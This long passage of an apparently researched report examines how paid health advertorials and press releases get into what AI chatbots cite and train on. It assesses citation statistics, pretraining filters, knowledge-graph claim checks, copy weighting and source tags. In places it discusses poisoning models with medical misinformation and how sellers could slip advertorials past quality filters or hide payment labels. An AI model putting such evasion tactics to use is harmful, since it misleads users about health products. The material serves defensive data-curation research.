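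### Does an unknown name do worse?

Monaco and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with search off. They put the text of five real product pages into the prompt and had four models rank them. On one page, they changed only the brand and product names. The page had an average rank of 3.21 under its real names and 3.65 under invented ones, a loss of 0.44 places. The invented product name accounted for 0.14 of the loss and the invented brand for 0.30.

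A less popular real brand ranked 0.19 places above the invented one when both had the same invented product name. A better-known brand ranked only 0.05 places higher still, which could be chance. Recognition seems to have helped, but being better known made little or no difference.

This helps reconcile the audit with Parikh's results. Monaco and colleagues counted every brand that an answer mentioned, and popular brands came up more often. Parikh looked mainly at the single brand a model chose, after the famous ones had made the list. Popularity may help a brand get onto a model's list without making it the model's choice. For an unknown supplement, advertorials might then help mainly by making the name familiar enough to be listed. The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't vary how much training text mentioned a brand.

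Rewriting the page hardly mattered when the facts stayed the same. The researchers tried three styles, including a more authoritative one, and the average gain was 0.02 places, with an interval that rules out more than 0.05. Monaco and colleagues mention an earlier study in which authority-style marketing did overcome the advantage of known brands, but that marketing included unverified or invented clinical claims. Sellers don't always keep to the facts, and the marketing of Pure Green Coffee was closer to the text in that study than to a rewrite that leaves the facts unchanged.

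The audit did not cover supplements or medical treatments. Its closest questions were about skin care, such as the best retinol or anti-wrinkle eye cream. The questions were also short. When the researchers described a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible before asking the question, the advantage from ten times as many searches fell from 0.98 to 0.80 answers per 100. People who tell a chatbot more about themselves may get less predictable recommendations.

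### How often do answers cite paid text?

The most widely quoted figures come from Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations firms. Muck Rack (2025) announced that more than 95% of the links in AI answers led to non-paid sources, and that 85% of those were earned media. The company benefits if its clients believe this, since they try to win such coverage. In *Proving PR's Power*, a presentation by Edelsburg, a Muck Rack executive, has the heading "You Can't Pay to Influence LLMs".

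Muck Rack's announcement was itself a press release distributed by GlobeNewswire. A copy appeared on the *Mammoth Times* business site, which also carried the release about the bone-strengthening belt.

The 95% depends on what counts as paid. PR Daily's *Updated data gives new peek into what’s fueling AI search today* reports that in the May 2026 edition of the study, "paid and advertorial" content made up 0.3% of citations and press releases, listed separately, made up 1.1%. So a release that a company paid a wire service to publish isn't counted as paid. Muck Rack's *Generative Pulse* (2026) puts the total at more than 25 million links, so the two shares come to roughly 75,000 and 275,000.

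The figures for press releases have also changed since publication. The table compares the December 2025 edition of Muck Rack's *What is AI Reading?* with the May 2026 edition, as quoted by McCormick (2026) in *What is AI actually reading* and by PR Daily.

| Period | Press release share, as reported in December 2025 | As reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| December 2025 | 1% | 6% |
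| May 2026 | not yet measured | 1.1% |

Both older figures grew sixfold, so Muck Rack evidently changed how it counts. The revised December figure matters for the headline claim because, if companies had paid to distribute all of those releases, paid text would have made up at least 6% of citations that month, and the non-paid share would have been below 95%. Press releases' share of citations then fell in May, mostly because ChatGPT cited them less often.

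Other categories may contain paid text. If Muck Rack sorts citations by website, a press release on a newspaper's site would count as journalism. Corporate blogs and other company content made up 24% of citations in May, and earned media made up 84%. If both are shares of all citations, at least 8% must count as both, so "earned" can't mean only independent reporting.

Press releases can also make up a small share of citations overall but most of the citations on a few narrow questions. If one question in a hundred drew only on press releases and the rest cited none, the overall share would be about 1%. The answers about Turkish hair transplant clinics may be an example. New releases may also have an advantage, since the December edition found that AI systems cite pages most often within seven days of publication.

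Three independent studies cover commercial sources, but none gives a share for paid releases or advertorials. The Simon Fraser University audit counted links to businesses selling treatments, but a seller's own website isn't a paid article. Researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre noticed that AI-generated search snippets tended to feature more commercial results. Germain mentioned a study in which ChatGPT, asked for the best product of some kind, cited a list whose publisher ranked itself first about 44% of the time.

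Measuring that share requires reading the cited pages, because the web address won't always identify the source. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test of eight AI search tools in March 2025, found that the tools sometimes cited syndicated or copied versions of news articles instead of the originals. A tool that did the same with a TruHeight release could link the user to an Oregon newspaper.

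## Can filters remove advertorials from training data?

Filters could probably remove most paid releases that still look like press releases, but they would miss more of the advertorials that read like independent articles. They would also delete useful pages. The last two columns of the table are predictions based on how each filter works, not measurements.

| Filter | What it reads | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
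|---|---|---|---|
| Domain blocklist | The page's address | Releases on the wire services' own sites | Copies on newspaper and brokerage sites |
| Dateline rule | Wire services' names in the text | Copies with a dateline or source line | Copies without either, and sponsored reviews |
| Page-type classifier | The structure and purpose of the text | Conventional press releases | Paid reviews, rankings and features |
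| Commercial-bias classifier | Tone, balance and sales pitch | Obvious sales copy | Paid articles in a neutral tone |
| Medical claim check | Statements about substances and diseases | False claims about well-studied ingredients | Claims about new brands |

### Addresses and datelines

Blocklists take little effort to apply, and developers already use them against spam and adult sites. But blocking PR Newswire's domain would leave the copies on partner sites, just as a blocklist would have missed most of the Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues found. Blocking the partner sites as well would remove real journalism, such as the local reporting in the *La Grande Observer*, which ran TruHeight's announcement.

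A dateline rule would instead delete any page whose text credits a wire service. It would catch three of the five TruHeight articles compared earlier (VBData, Webull and the *La Grande Observer*). It would miss Chain Drug Review's rewrite and the Ingredients Insight copy, so it could delete the copies that show where the text came from and keep one that doesn't.

Developers could reduce this problem by first grouping near-copies, then deleting any group in which at least one copy names a wire service. That would catch copies with missing datelines, as long as the rest of the text was similar enough. It would miss an article that a journalist had thoroughly rewritten, or a blog review that never went through a wire service.

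### What quality filters look for

Most developers rely on general quality filters, which aren't designed to find advertising. FineWeb-Edu's developers had a large language model rate sample pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. The rating instructions, published in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), award up to five points. A page earns the first point for basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains "advertisements and promotional material". The other points depend on how well the page suits teaching and how clearly it is written, and no points depend on who paid for the page or whether its claims are true.

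The advertising clause makes sense for a good biology lesson surrounded by ads, but not for an advertorial, where the lesson and the ad are the same text. An article that explains how children's bones grow and then recommends a supplement could earn the first point for its biology and more points for its clarity. Developers commonly keep pages that score at least 3.

Some later filters have kept the clause. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) includes a Portuguese translation of it. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) uses a different scale, but still gives a point for factual content mixed with ads. The scale in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), written for a Hindi model, doesn't mention advertising, but gives 2 out of 5 to text that mixes educational and other material.

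These filters remove plain ads. When GPT-4o rated pages for the Portuguese project, 52% scored zero for educational value and only about 10% scored 3 or more. The developers describe many of the pages that fit none of their categories as simple listings or advertisements. An advertorial is more likely than a listing to pass because it contains an explanation as well as a product.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer et al., 2026) extends the English criteria to more than 100 languages. The researchers translated about 5 million web documents into English, scored them with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters, and trained new classifiers to predict those scores from the original text. The classifiers learned the English criteria even for languages missing from their training data. Filters made this way will probably let advertising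 through, as the English ones do.

Style affects the scores as well. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. About 6% of the pages (7% in the paper's abstract) scored 2 or less before the rewrite and reached the cutoff of 3 after it. Two other filters gave similar results, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

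Part of the problem is the ratings that the classifiers learn from. When people applied the FineWeb-Edu instructions to 100 pages, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

A seller could therefore improve an advertorial's chances of passing a filter by making it sound like an encyclopedia. A developer could accidentally help advertorials pass by rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia before scoring them. Graf and colleagues found that this kind of rewriting preserves most planted claims.

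### Can a classifier recognise commercial bias?

Newer tools ask about marketing directly. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, trained small language models to label documents on 18 properties, including page type, business sector and commercial bias. The bias scale has five levels:

- **None:** no commercial influence, as in an academic paper.
- **Minimal:** mentions products but stays objective, as in a balanced review.
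- **Moderate:** mixes information and promotion, as in sponsored content "with actual value".
- **Heavy:** mainly promotional, as in marketing disguised as information.
- **Pure marketing:** exists only to sell, as in a brochure.

Advertorials can fall on both sides of the line between moderate and heavy. If a developer removed only the top two levels, a sponsored article with some useful advice could stay in the data. Removing the moderate level too would delete company blogs with useful information.

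The model's bias rating depends on whether the language is promotional, whether the text aims to inform or sell, whether it mentions drawbacks or alternatives, and how openly it urges the reader to buy. None of these criteria is evidence that someone paid for the text. If GlobeNewswire's "Syndicated Articles" are as neutral as the company advertises, they should get lower bias scores than a press release, even though clients pay for them.

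The page-type label has a different gap, the lack of a "paid article" type. Its "press release" type covers announcements by organisations, which typically have features such as quotations from executives, so it fits TruHeight's releases well. The model would more likely label Scarlet's sponsored review as a review. It can give a page several types, which may help with mixed formats.

Idahl and colleagues used the labels to audit Nemotron-CC, a corpus whose developers had sorted pages into five tiers by overall quality score. They examined 10,000 documents from each tier. The top tiers were better on average, but even the one called "high" contained heavily biased text and pure marketing.

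The accuracy of the bias labels is uncertain. The largest propella-1 model scored 0.779 on a combined measure of agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, where 1 is perfect. This compares its labels with those of another language model rather than those of people who know which pages sellers paid for. If both models mislabel a well-written advertorial as journalism, the measure counts that as agreement.

Computing time is less of an obstacle. The largest model can label a million documents in about 10.3 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At that rate, labelling the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication for Olmo 3 would take about 100,000 chip-hours. Idahl and colleagues have already labelled around 500 million documents in about three and a half hours using 3,936 older chips at once.

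They have also published labels for 156 million English documents from Nemotron-CC. A researcher could use these to count health pages labelled as both press releases and heavily biased, without relabelling the corpus. The count would miss disguised advertorials, but it could give a first estimate of how much overt health marketing remains in a widely used corpus.

### Checking health claims against a medical reference

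Another approach is to check a page's claims, regardless of who wrote it. Alber and colleagues did this for the output of models they had trained on medical misinformation. Prompting and further training had failed to correct these models. The researchers used a biomedical knowledge graph, a network of medical concepts joined by relationships such as "treats" or "causes". According to TechSpot, their software finds medical terms in a model's answer and compares the phrases with the graph.

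NYU Langone reports that the check flagged 91.9% of the malicious content the affected models produced, a measure called sensitivity. The test covered 1,000 passages, according to Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025). Sensitivity doesn't measure how often a check flags accurate text, which matters a great deal when most of the text is accurate.

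Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, tested a more detailed version of the idea called FAITH. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o breaks an answer into simple claims, such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis".
2. The software matches the terms in each claim to concepts in the graph.
3. It finds the shortest chain of relationships connecting them.
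4. It scores the claim by how direct the chain is and how closely its relationships match the one claimed.

Across answers to 16 questions, FAITH's scores had a correlation of about 0.70 with doctors' ratings, the highest of any method tested. It was less reliable at finding the claim that doctors considered most wrong. About 65% of the claims it picked were ones the doctors had picked (precision), and it found 59% of theirs (recall). The doctors' choice was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 83.6% of the time.

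Both teams designed their checks for model answers. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim and colleagues, 2025) describes other work that checks web and social media claims against sources such as medical papers and official guidance. Much of that work concerns COVID-19, so its methods may not be as accurate on supplement marketing.

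#### Why checking answers differs from cleaning a corpus

An answer usually makes its claims directly, but a web page may quote a claim to debunk it. An article that rejects the claim that green coffee burns fat contains the same words as the advertorial, so a filter that didn't distinguish between them would delete both.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. If a check wrongly flags an answer, the system can look for more evidence or decline to respond. Zhou and colleagues tried both with GPT-4o, and its answers to medical exam questions became more accurate. But a model never learns from a page that a filter wrongly deletes before training, and the developer may never notice the mistake.

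An answer check catches false claims from live search as well as from training. But it doesn't change what the model has learned, so a shopping agent could still act on a false belief that it never states.

#### Why a new brand may be missing

The main graph behind FAITH contains about 3.4 million medical concepts from more than 200 specialist vocabularies, but it is unlikely to include a supplement brand launched last month. If FAITH can't match a claim's terms to the graph, it labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the score. If a developer used FAITH to clean a corpus, an advertorial about a new brand might pass because FAITH hadn't checked its main claim.

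Alber and colleagues' check does the opposite, marking statements it can't verify as potential misinformation, according to Hackaday. It would therefore flag an advertorial for a new pill, but might also flag a regulator's accurate warning about the same pill. Neither method works for products that its reference doesn't cover.

Looking up ingredients instead of brands would help in some cases. A filter could use the British register of rejected health claims to identify a false claim about green coffee under any brand name. But an ingredient's known effects don't show that a particular blend works or contains a high enough dose.

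Many advertorials also exaggerate the strength of the evidence rather than inventing a medical relationship. "Vitamin D supports bones" and "our gummies are clinically proven to make children taller" may involve some of the same concepts. But checking the second claim requires details of the trial, including its size and design, which a general graph of substances and diseases may not contain. References also go out of date. TechSpot notes that even PubMed, the main database of medical papers, includes treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

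### How many other pages would a filter remove?

Even an accurate filter can remove more other pages than advertorials if advertorials are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of a million documents are advertorials, and a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of everything else. It would remove 4,750 advertorials and 19,900 other pages.

| | In the corpus | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
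| Advertorials | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 |
| Other pages | 995,000 | 19,900 | 975,100 |

Only about 19% of the removed pages are advertorials. In general, if a share $b$ of the documents are advertorials and the filter catches a share $t$ of them while wrongly flagging a share $f$ of the rest, the advertorial share of what it removes is

$$\frac{tb}{tb + f(1-b)}.$$

With the other rates unchanged, 71% of the removed pages would be advertorials if advertorials made up 5% of the corpus, but only 2% would be if they made up 0.05%. In the original example, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about 0.48% of other pages for at least half of the pages it removed to be advertorials.

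Screening only health pages would reduce mistaken removals. Suppose 65,000 of the million documents are health pages, close to the share that Wettig and colleagues found in web text, and 1,000 of those are advertorials. The same filter would remove 950 advertorials and 1,280 other health pages, so 43% of its removals would be correct.

A developer might accept the filter even though only 19% of the pages it removes are advertorials. It cuts the advertorial share of the corpus from 0.5% to about 0.03% and loses only 2% of the other pages, far less than developers already discard. The bigger problem is that the lost pages would tend to be the ones that most resemble advertorials, such as honest product reviews, hospital newsletters and articles that quote marketing to criticise it.

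Losing a few critical articles could matter a lot for an obscure product. In the earlier example, a pill had 12 surviving rewrites of its press release and one critical article. If the filter caught each rewrite with 95% probability, independently of the others, it would still miss at least one 46% of the time.

A weaker filter could be worse than no filter. Suppose it caught each rewrite only half the time and had a 30% chance of deleting the critical article because it quoted the seller. Some rewrites would almost always remain, so in about 30% of cases the filter would remove the criticism and leave only endorsements in the corpus.

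### What else would a model lose?

Press releases also carry health information that a model should learn. Drug companies use them to announce approvals and trial results, and manufacturers and regulators use them for recalls. The FTC also publicises its cases in press releases, so a filter that removed every press release could delete both TruHeight's claims and the FTC's announcement of its case over those claims.

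Quality also varies within the category. Supplement industry groups left out sample sizes far more often than the other organisations that Wang and colleagues studied. A filter based only on page type would treat a careful release from a public agency much like one from a seller.

Combining labels should reduce the amount of useful text a filter removes. For example, a developer could use Idahl and colleagues' labels to remove only the health-related press releases that also have heavy commercial bias. Most government recall notices should then remain. A drug company's approval announcement might still be removed for being promotional, even if it is correct. Removing it would do little harm if the regulator's own notice or independent news coverage stayed in the corpus.

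In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia and colleagues cite a 2021 study of C4 by Dodge and colleagues, which found that the corpus's filters had disproportionately excluded certain groups of content, some of them related to health. Those filters weren't designed to detect false medical claims, so the study doesn't show what a claim checker would remove. But it does show why developers should compare the health pages before and after filtering, instead of checking only how much text is left.

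A model that has seen little marketing might also be worse at recognising it. It may need to see sellers' claims alongside independent findings to learn that sellers often exaggerate, much as the models in *Taken out of context* learned which of two outlets to trust. This would matter most during live search, when the model has to judge advertorials published after its training.

The risk is speculative, and no realistic filter would remove all marketing. Consumer guides and news reports would still describe how companies advertise. Developers could also add labelled examples of advertorials later in training, or give paid text less weight instead of deleting it.

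*Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) describes a related problem with ads that chatbots might show. Developers use people's reactions to chatbot answers as training data. If the sponsored parts of those answers stay in without a label, the model may keep favouring the sponsor. If developers delete the sponsored parts but keep the reactions, the reactions may refer to missing text, which could teach the model to make things up. Deleting a whole web page avoids most of this second problem. The paper is an argument about future systems, not an experiment.

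### Has anyone filtered a corpus and retrained a model?

No one appears to have published an experiment that removed health advertorials from a corpus, retrained a model and measured what it said about the products. Idahl and colleagues haven't yet tested whether filtering with their labels improves a model, and they call this the most important next step. They also cite research by Myntti and colleagues in which choosing training text by type could either improve or harm a model.

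Sabolčec and colleagues kept the top-scoring 10% of documents in each language and used them to pretrain models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Model-based filtering gave better test results than simple rules alone on the same web data. But these were general tests of knowledge, language and reasoning, with no questions about products. A model could improve on these tests while still repeating the claim that a supplement makes children taller. Similarly, standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the models that Alber and colleagues had trained on misinformation.

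In a trivia experiment closer in design to filtering advertorials, Kandpal and colleagues deleted the relevant documents from a model's training data, and the model's accuracy fell. But they knew the answers in advance and could search for them by name, whereas a developer would have to find advertorials for products nobody had listed.

Removing advertorials might not make a model sceptical either, since the chatbots that Kaur and colleagues tested agreed with about half of the health claims the researchers invented.

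## Can training give less weight to paid sources?

Training can probably give less weight to paid sources, though nobody appears to have tried this on health marketing. A developer can keep advertorials in the corpus and reduce their influence, either by training on them less often or by labeling each document with its source so that the model can learn to treat sources differently. Classification errors do less harm than they would with a filter, because a hospital newsletter misclassified as an advertorial loses some influence but stays in the training data.

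### Making copies count for less

A document's sampling weight sets how often it comes up in training compared with other documents. Suppose a corpus contains $n$ near-copies of a text, and the developer gives each one a weight of

$$\frac{1}{n^a}.$$

If each of a release's $n$ copies has a weight of $1/n^a$, where the developer chooses $a$, the copies together weigh $n \times 1/n^a = n^{1-a}$. The table shows how $a$ affects the weight of a release with 400 copies, compared with a single article of weight 1 that criticises the product.

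| $a$ | Weight of each copy | Total weight of the copies | Support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 20 | 95.2% |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 1 | 50% |

When $a$ is 1, the copies together count as one document, as they would after perfect deduplication, but every version stays available for training. Deduplication might keep only the copy of TruHeight's release that omits the trial's sample size, while weighting would let the model sometimes train on the full text.

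Copies should get less weight because they aren't independent evidence. A report supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two doctors each test a supplement, and each is twice as likely to report success if it works as if it doesn't. Two favourable reports then multiply the odds that it works by four. A website that automatically prints a wire service's feed would print the release whether or not the supplement worked, so its copy leaves the odds unchanged. The number of such copies shows only how much distribution the seller bought. An editor who chooses and checks stories adds some evidence, which is a reason to keep $a$ below 1 for text that editors pick themselves.

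Language models don't reliably give less weight to less credible sources on their own. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about an invented person, building or product, with each table attributed to a made-up source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's table appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's, even though both copies came from the same user. Naming two users above a single table had much less effect, so the models were responding to repeated text more than to the number of sources. Fine-tuning one small model to disregard repetition and telling it to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 78%. The study tested text in the prompt, so the result applies most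 directly to a chatbot whose search returns several copies of one press release.

Some developers now give copied text more weight, because moderately copied pages tend to be better than average. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a web corpus in more than 1,000 languages, cites a scheme by Tang and colleagues that keeps one copy of each document but repeats it in training based on how many copies it had. A document with 101 to 1,000 copies appears eight times, which for a release with 400 copies is equivalent to setting $a$ at about 0.65.

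*FineWeb2* found that the most heavily copied pages were generally of lower quality, so it gave them no extra repeats. It repeated other documents up to ten times if documents with a similar number of copies tended to pass its quality filters. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a Portuguese corpus, gives more weight to documents with more copies, but caps the weight for very large groups, which are often spam. A release with a few dozen copies could get extra weight under either scheme.

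A developer also has to count copies across the whole corpus. FineWeb, the English corpus, combines many snapshots of the web that its developers deduplicated separately, so a release that stays online for years can appear in it many times. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) reports that a second round of deduplication, which also grouped pages by meaning, removed about 80% of the documents in a set of FineWeb pages on manufacturing. Grouping by meaning could catch rewritten releases that ordinary deduplication misses. But an article criticising TruHeight's trial discusses the same product and figures as the release, so the software might group the two and reduce the weight of both.

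The nearest published relative of the $1/n^a$ rule is a method by He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*. They scored how common a document's wording was, using the average probability $p$ that a simple model of four-token sequences gave to its tokens, and set the weight in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^T.$$

The exponent $T$ has the same role as $a$. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens, averaged 36.8% accuracy with ordinary sampling, 37.4% after conventional deduplication and 38.6% with the weights across 12 tasks covering reading, common sense and general knowledge. Developers therefore have a reason to use such weights even if they don't care about advertorials. The largest weight was only ten times the smallest, though, so 400 copies of a release could still count as much as 40 of the least common documents. None of the tasks tested whether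 the weights made a model believe fewer marketing claims.

Neither method distinguishes paid releases from other widely copied text. Hundreds of newspapers may carry the same news agency report, and hundreds of sites may copy a recall notice that a model needs to see several times to learn. A developer could set $a$ to 1 only for groups that contain a known paid release and use a gentler value elsewhere.

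### Telling the model where a text came from

The second method puts a source tag, such as the site's web address, before each document. If $u$ is the tag, training now reduces the average of

$$-\log P(x_t \mid u, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

The model can then learn which kinds of text follow which tags. But users ask questions without tags, so the method helps only if training with tags also changes how the model answers without them.

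In a later experiment with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a tag helps a model learn from good sources when most of its data is junk. One-eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, and the rest came from biographies of so many other people that each appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. After 100 exposures to each useful biography, models learned up to 20 times less than they did without the junk. When the same special token was placed before every useful biography, with no explanation of its meaning, models learned half as much as they did without the junk after 100 exposures, and just as much after 300.

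Adding a unique token to the junk instead also worked. The researchers saw little practical use for this, because junk comes from many different sites, but a developer who could identify paid releases could tag them this way. However, the junk in the experiment only competed with the useful biographies for the model's capacity and didn't contradict them. Junk that repeated information about the same 1,000 people did no harm. Repeated advertorials may likewise not stop a model from learning other facts, but the model could still learn the advertorials' claims.

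Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tagged real web text by putting each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training, then dropped the names for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests. Models trained without tags averaged 55.7% with 160 billion tokens and matched the tagged model with 240 billion.

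Random codes worked just as well as domain names, so the tags evidently helped by showing which documents belonged together, not by conveying that a site was respectable. But the models still learned to associate particular sites with particular kinds of content. On a test of common sense, the tagged model scored 60.9% when the question followed the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it followed the address of a message board known for offensive content.

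The last stage of training uses text without tags. Without that stage, the model's average on questions that had no tag fell to 50.3%. But any advertorials in that stage would also lack tags, and they would come at the end of training, when new text tends to have more influence. A developer could leave known paid text out of that stage.

Later work suggests that tags need to be specific. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models given full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while tags for quality, topic or format gave no noticeable speed-up. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores did help, but that combining two useful kinds of tag added nothing to the final result. A bare "paid" tag might therefore do little for general performance, while a tag naming the wire service and the client might do more. However, these studies measured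 how fast models learned, not whether they kept a source's claims separate from what they believed.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) had a different aim. They wanted a model to name the training document behind its answer. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100,000 documents of invented biographical facts, each with its own identifying code. When the code followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of test questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those answers. The repeated codes made the training text about 80% longer. If a model could do this for real web pages, it could tell a parent that its claim about a height supplement came from the seller's press release. However, each fact in the experiment appeared in only one document, while a marketing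 claim may come from dozens.

Placing the code only at the start of a document made answers much less accurate. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to use the code as a cue for the fact, and so did worse without it. They didn't want this effect, but it is roughly what a developer would want for advertorials, since the model could produce their claims when the tag is present and would tend not to otherwise. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, however, notices inside documents did little to stop models from believing plausible claims, so developers can't rely on a tag alone to achieve this.

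### Can a model learn to distrust a tag?

A tag would be more useful if a model could learn from familiar products that paid claims are often wrong, then absorb less from a paid release about a new product. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested a similar kind of learning in a 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and wrote statements linking each alias to a name, each beginning with one of two meaningless tags. The first stage of training also included questions about the aliases, with answers that always agreed with the statements under one tag and never with those under the other.

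In the second stage, the model trained on new statements with no questions and answers to check them against. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when the statements had carried the reliable tag. The difference, which the researchers call small but significant, first became noticeable in a model with 1 billion parameters and was greater in larger models.

One result didn't fit, and the researchers couldn't explain it. When they asked directly who an alias referred to, statements with a new tag did better than those with the reliable tag. The first stage also had far clearer evidence than the web provides. A model could learn about a "paid" tag only from products that someone has independently examined. The moderate doubt that paid claims deserve is also harder to learn than a rule that one tag is always wrong.

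Current chatbots show little sign of having learned to give more weight to reliable news sites. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues asked 13 models numerical questions, then told them that a named news site had given a different answer. They repeated this nearly 670,000 times with 132 sites. The amount a model changed its answer had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Newer and larger models were no better at weighing reliability.

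The models' answers did not reflect everything they had learned about the sites. When the researchers asked the models to rate a site's reliability first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with a composite of established ratings. The size of the change in the models' answers then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. So even a model that has learned which sources are paid may need an instruction or further training to use that information.

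None of these experiments on tags or source trust tested claims about health products. The closest test is TruthfulQA, one of the ten that Gao and colleagues used, which includes some health misconceptions. Tags raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, or about 27 more of the 817 questions. Each method had only one training run, so this gain could be due to chance. Ordinary training on more text reached 37.8%.

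### How could a developer find out who paid?

Tags and payment-based weights both require a record of which pages are paid, and no single signal provides one. A dateline is the easiest signal to read, and as with filtering, one copy that still has it can identify its whole group of near-copies. How well this works depends on the deduplication settings. In the earlier example of two copies surrounded by a lot of other text, the chance that the copies are compared is about 44% with FineWeb's settings and 12% with Lee and colleagues' settings.

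Wire services also publish releases on their own sites, usually with the client's name. A developer could collect these originals and search the corpus for matching passages, as Waight and colleagues did with scripted news. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* can keep every duplicate and record which group it belongs to, so one known original could identify the other copies in its group.

Another clue is the "sponsored" attribute, or the older "nofollow", that Google asks sites to add to paid links in a page's HTML. The attribute is lost when software extracts the text, so a developer would have to record it before that step. It applies only to the link, so it doesn't show whether the article itself was paid for. An honest review that earns a commission may contain a marked link, and a paid article without links won't. Sites also use "nofollow" for unpaid links they don't vouch for.

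A database of outlets can identify a page's source when the page gives no sign of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) describes the best example, a dataset from October 2026. The researchers started from State Media Monitor, a database that classifies state media companies by funding, ownership and editorial control. They used a language model to suggest web addresses for each company's outlets and checked the suggestions by hand, which left 1,183 addresses. They then extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb2. After they dropped countries and languages with few pages, 118 million articles from 136 countries remained.

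The same steps would work for wire services and for sections of news sites that print paid releases. Some addresses in the state-media list cover only part of a site, so a similar list could include the *Mammoth Times* business subdomain without including the rest of the newspaper's site. Matching addresses would miss copies of a release on other sites, just as a blocklist would, so a developer would need to match the text as well.

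Li and colleagues also found that among English pages from state media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The sharp rise after mid-2024 came mostly from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers, which cut the number of their pages several-fold. If independent health publishers also block crawlers, a developer could give paid text very little weight and still have few other accounts of a product to train on.

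Graf and colleagues propose "provenance-aware filtering", in which developers flag or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. They also suggest comparing snapshots of a page over time and treating newly added user content as riskier. They proposed these methods for planted comments and tested neither, but both could be adapted to paid releases. A page that prints whatever a wire service sends is open to anyone who pays, and a release typically appears on hundreds of sites in near-identical form within hours. News agency stories spread in the same way, so timing could only support other evidence.

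### Who rates the sources, and who loses?

Reputable sites carry paid pages, so a tag based on the site's address could backfire. A TruHeight release on the *La Grande Observer*'s site would carry the same tag as the newspaper's own reporting and might benefit from the newspaper's record. The developer can avoid this by tagging every copy with the source of the original release. Random codes worked as well as real addresses in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so a code for each wire service and client might be enough.

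A second objection is that credibility lists contain disputed judgments. State Media Monitor classified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, as independent until 2025, when it moved the agency to the controlled group. That change alone put 58% of the 15.7 million English pages from US state media in that group. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models judge news brands, describes the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings it relied on as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Schuster and colleagues add that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than official sources. A patient's blog could also correctly report a product's side effects before any agency does.

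Ratings still have some value despite these disputes. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite research showing that rating systems for news sites broadly agree. But one score can't cover every subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues give the example of a medicines website that deserves more trust about drugs than about films. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an experiment designed around the same problem.

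Recording whether an article was paid for takes less judgment than rating its credibility, because people can check whether payment was made. Someone still has to decide what counts as paid, as Muck Rack's categories showed. Universities and public agencies also use wire services, but recording the client as well as the payment would at least let a model learn to treat a university and a supplement brand differently.

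Sellers may also hide payment if labelling an article reduces its influence. Suppose there are 100 equally influential paid articles, 60 of them labelled, and a developer gives the labelled ones a tenth of their normal weight. The combined influence of all the paid articles falls from 100 to 46. If half of the labelled articles then lose their labels, it rises to 73, and readers of those articles are no longer told about the payment. Disclosure law discourages this, but sellers who break it would gain influence if weights depended on voluntary labels. Matching text to the wire services' originals is harder to evade, because a seller who wants wide distribution has to give the wire service the text. It wouldn't catch an article that a seller secretly bought from one publisher.

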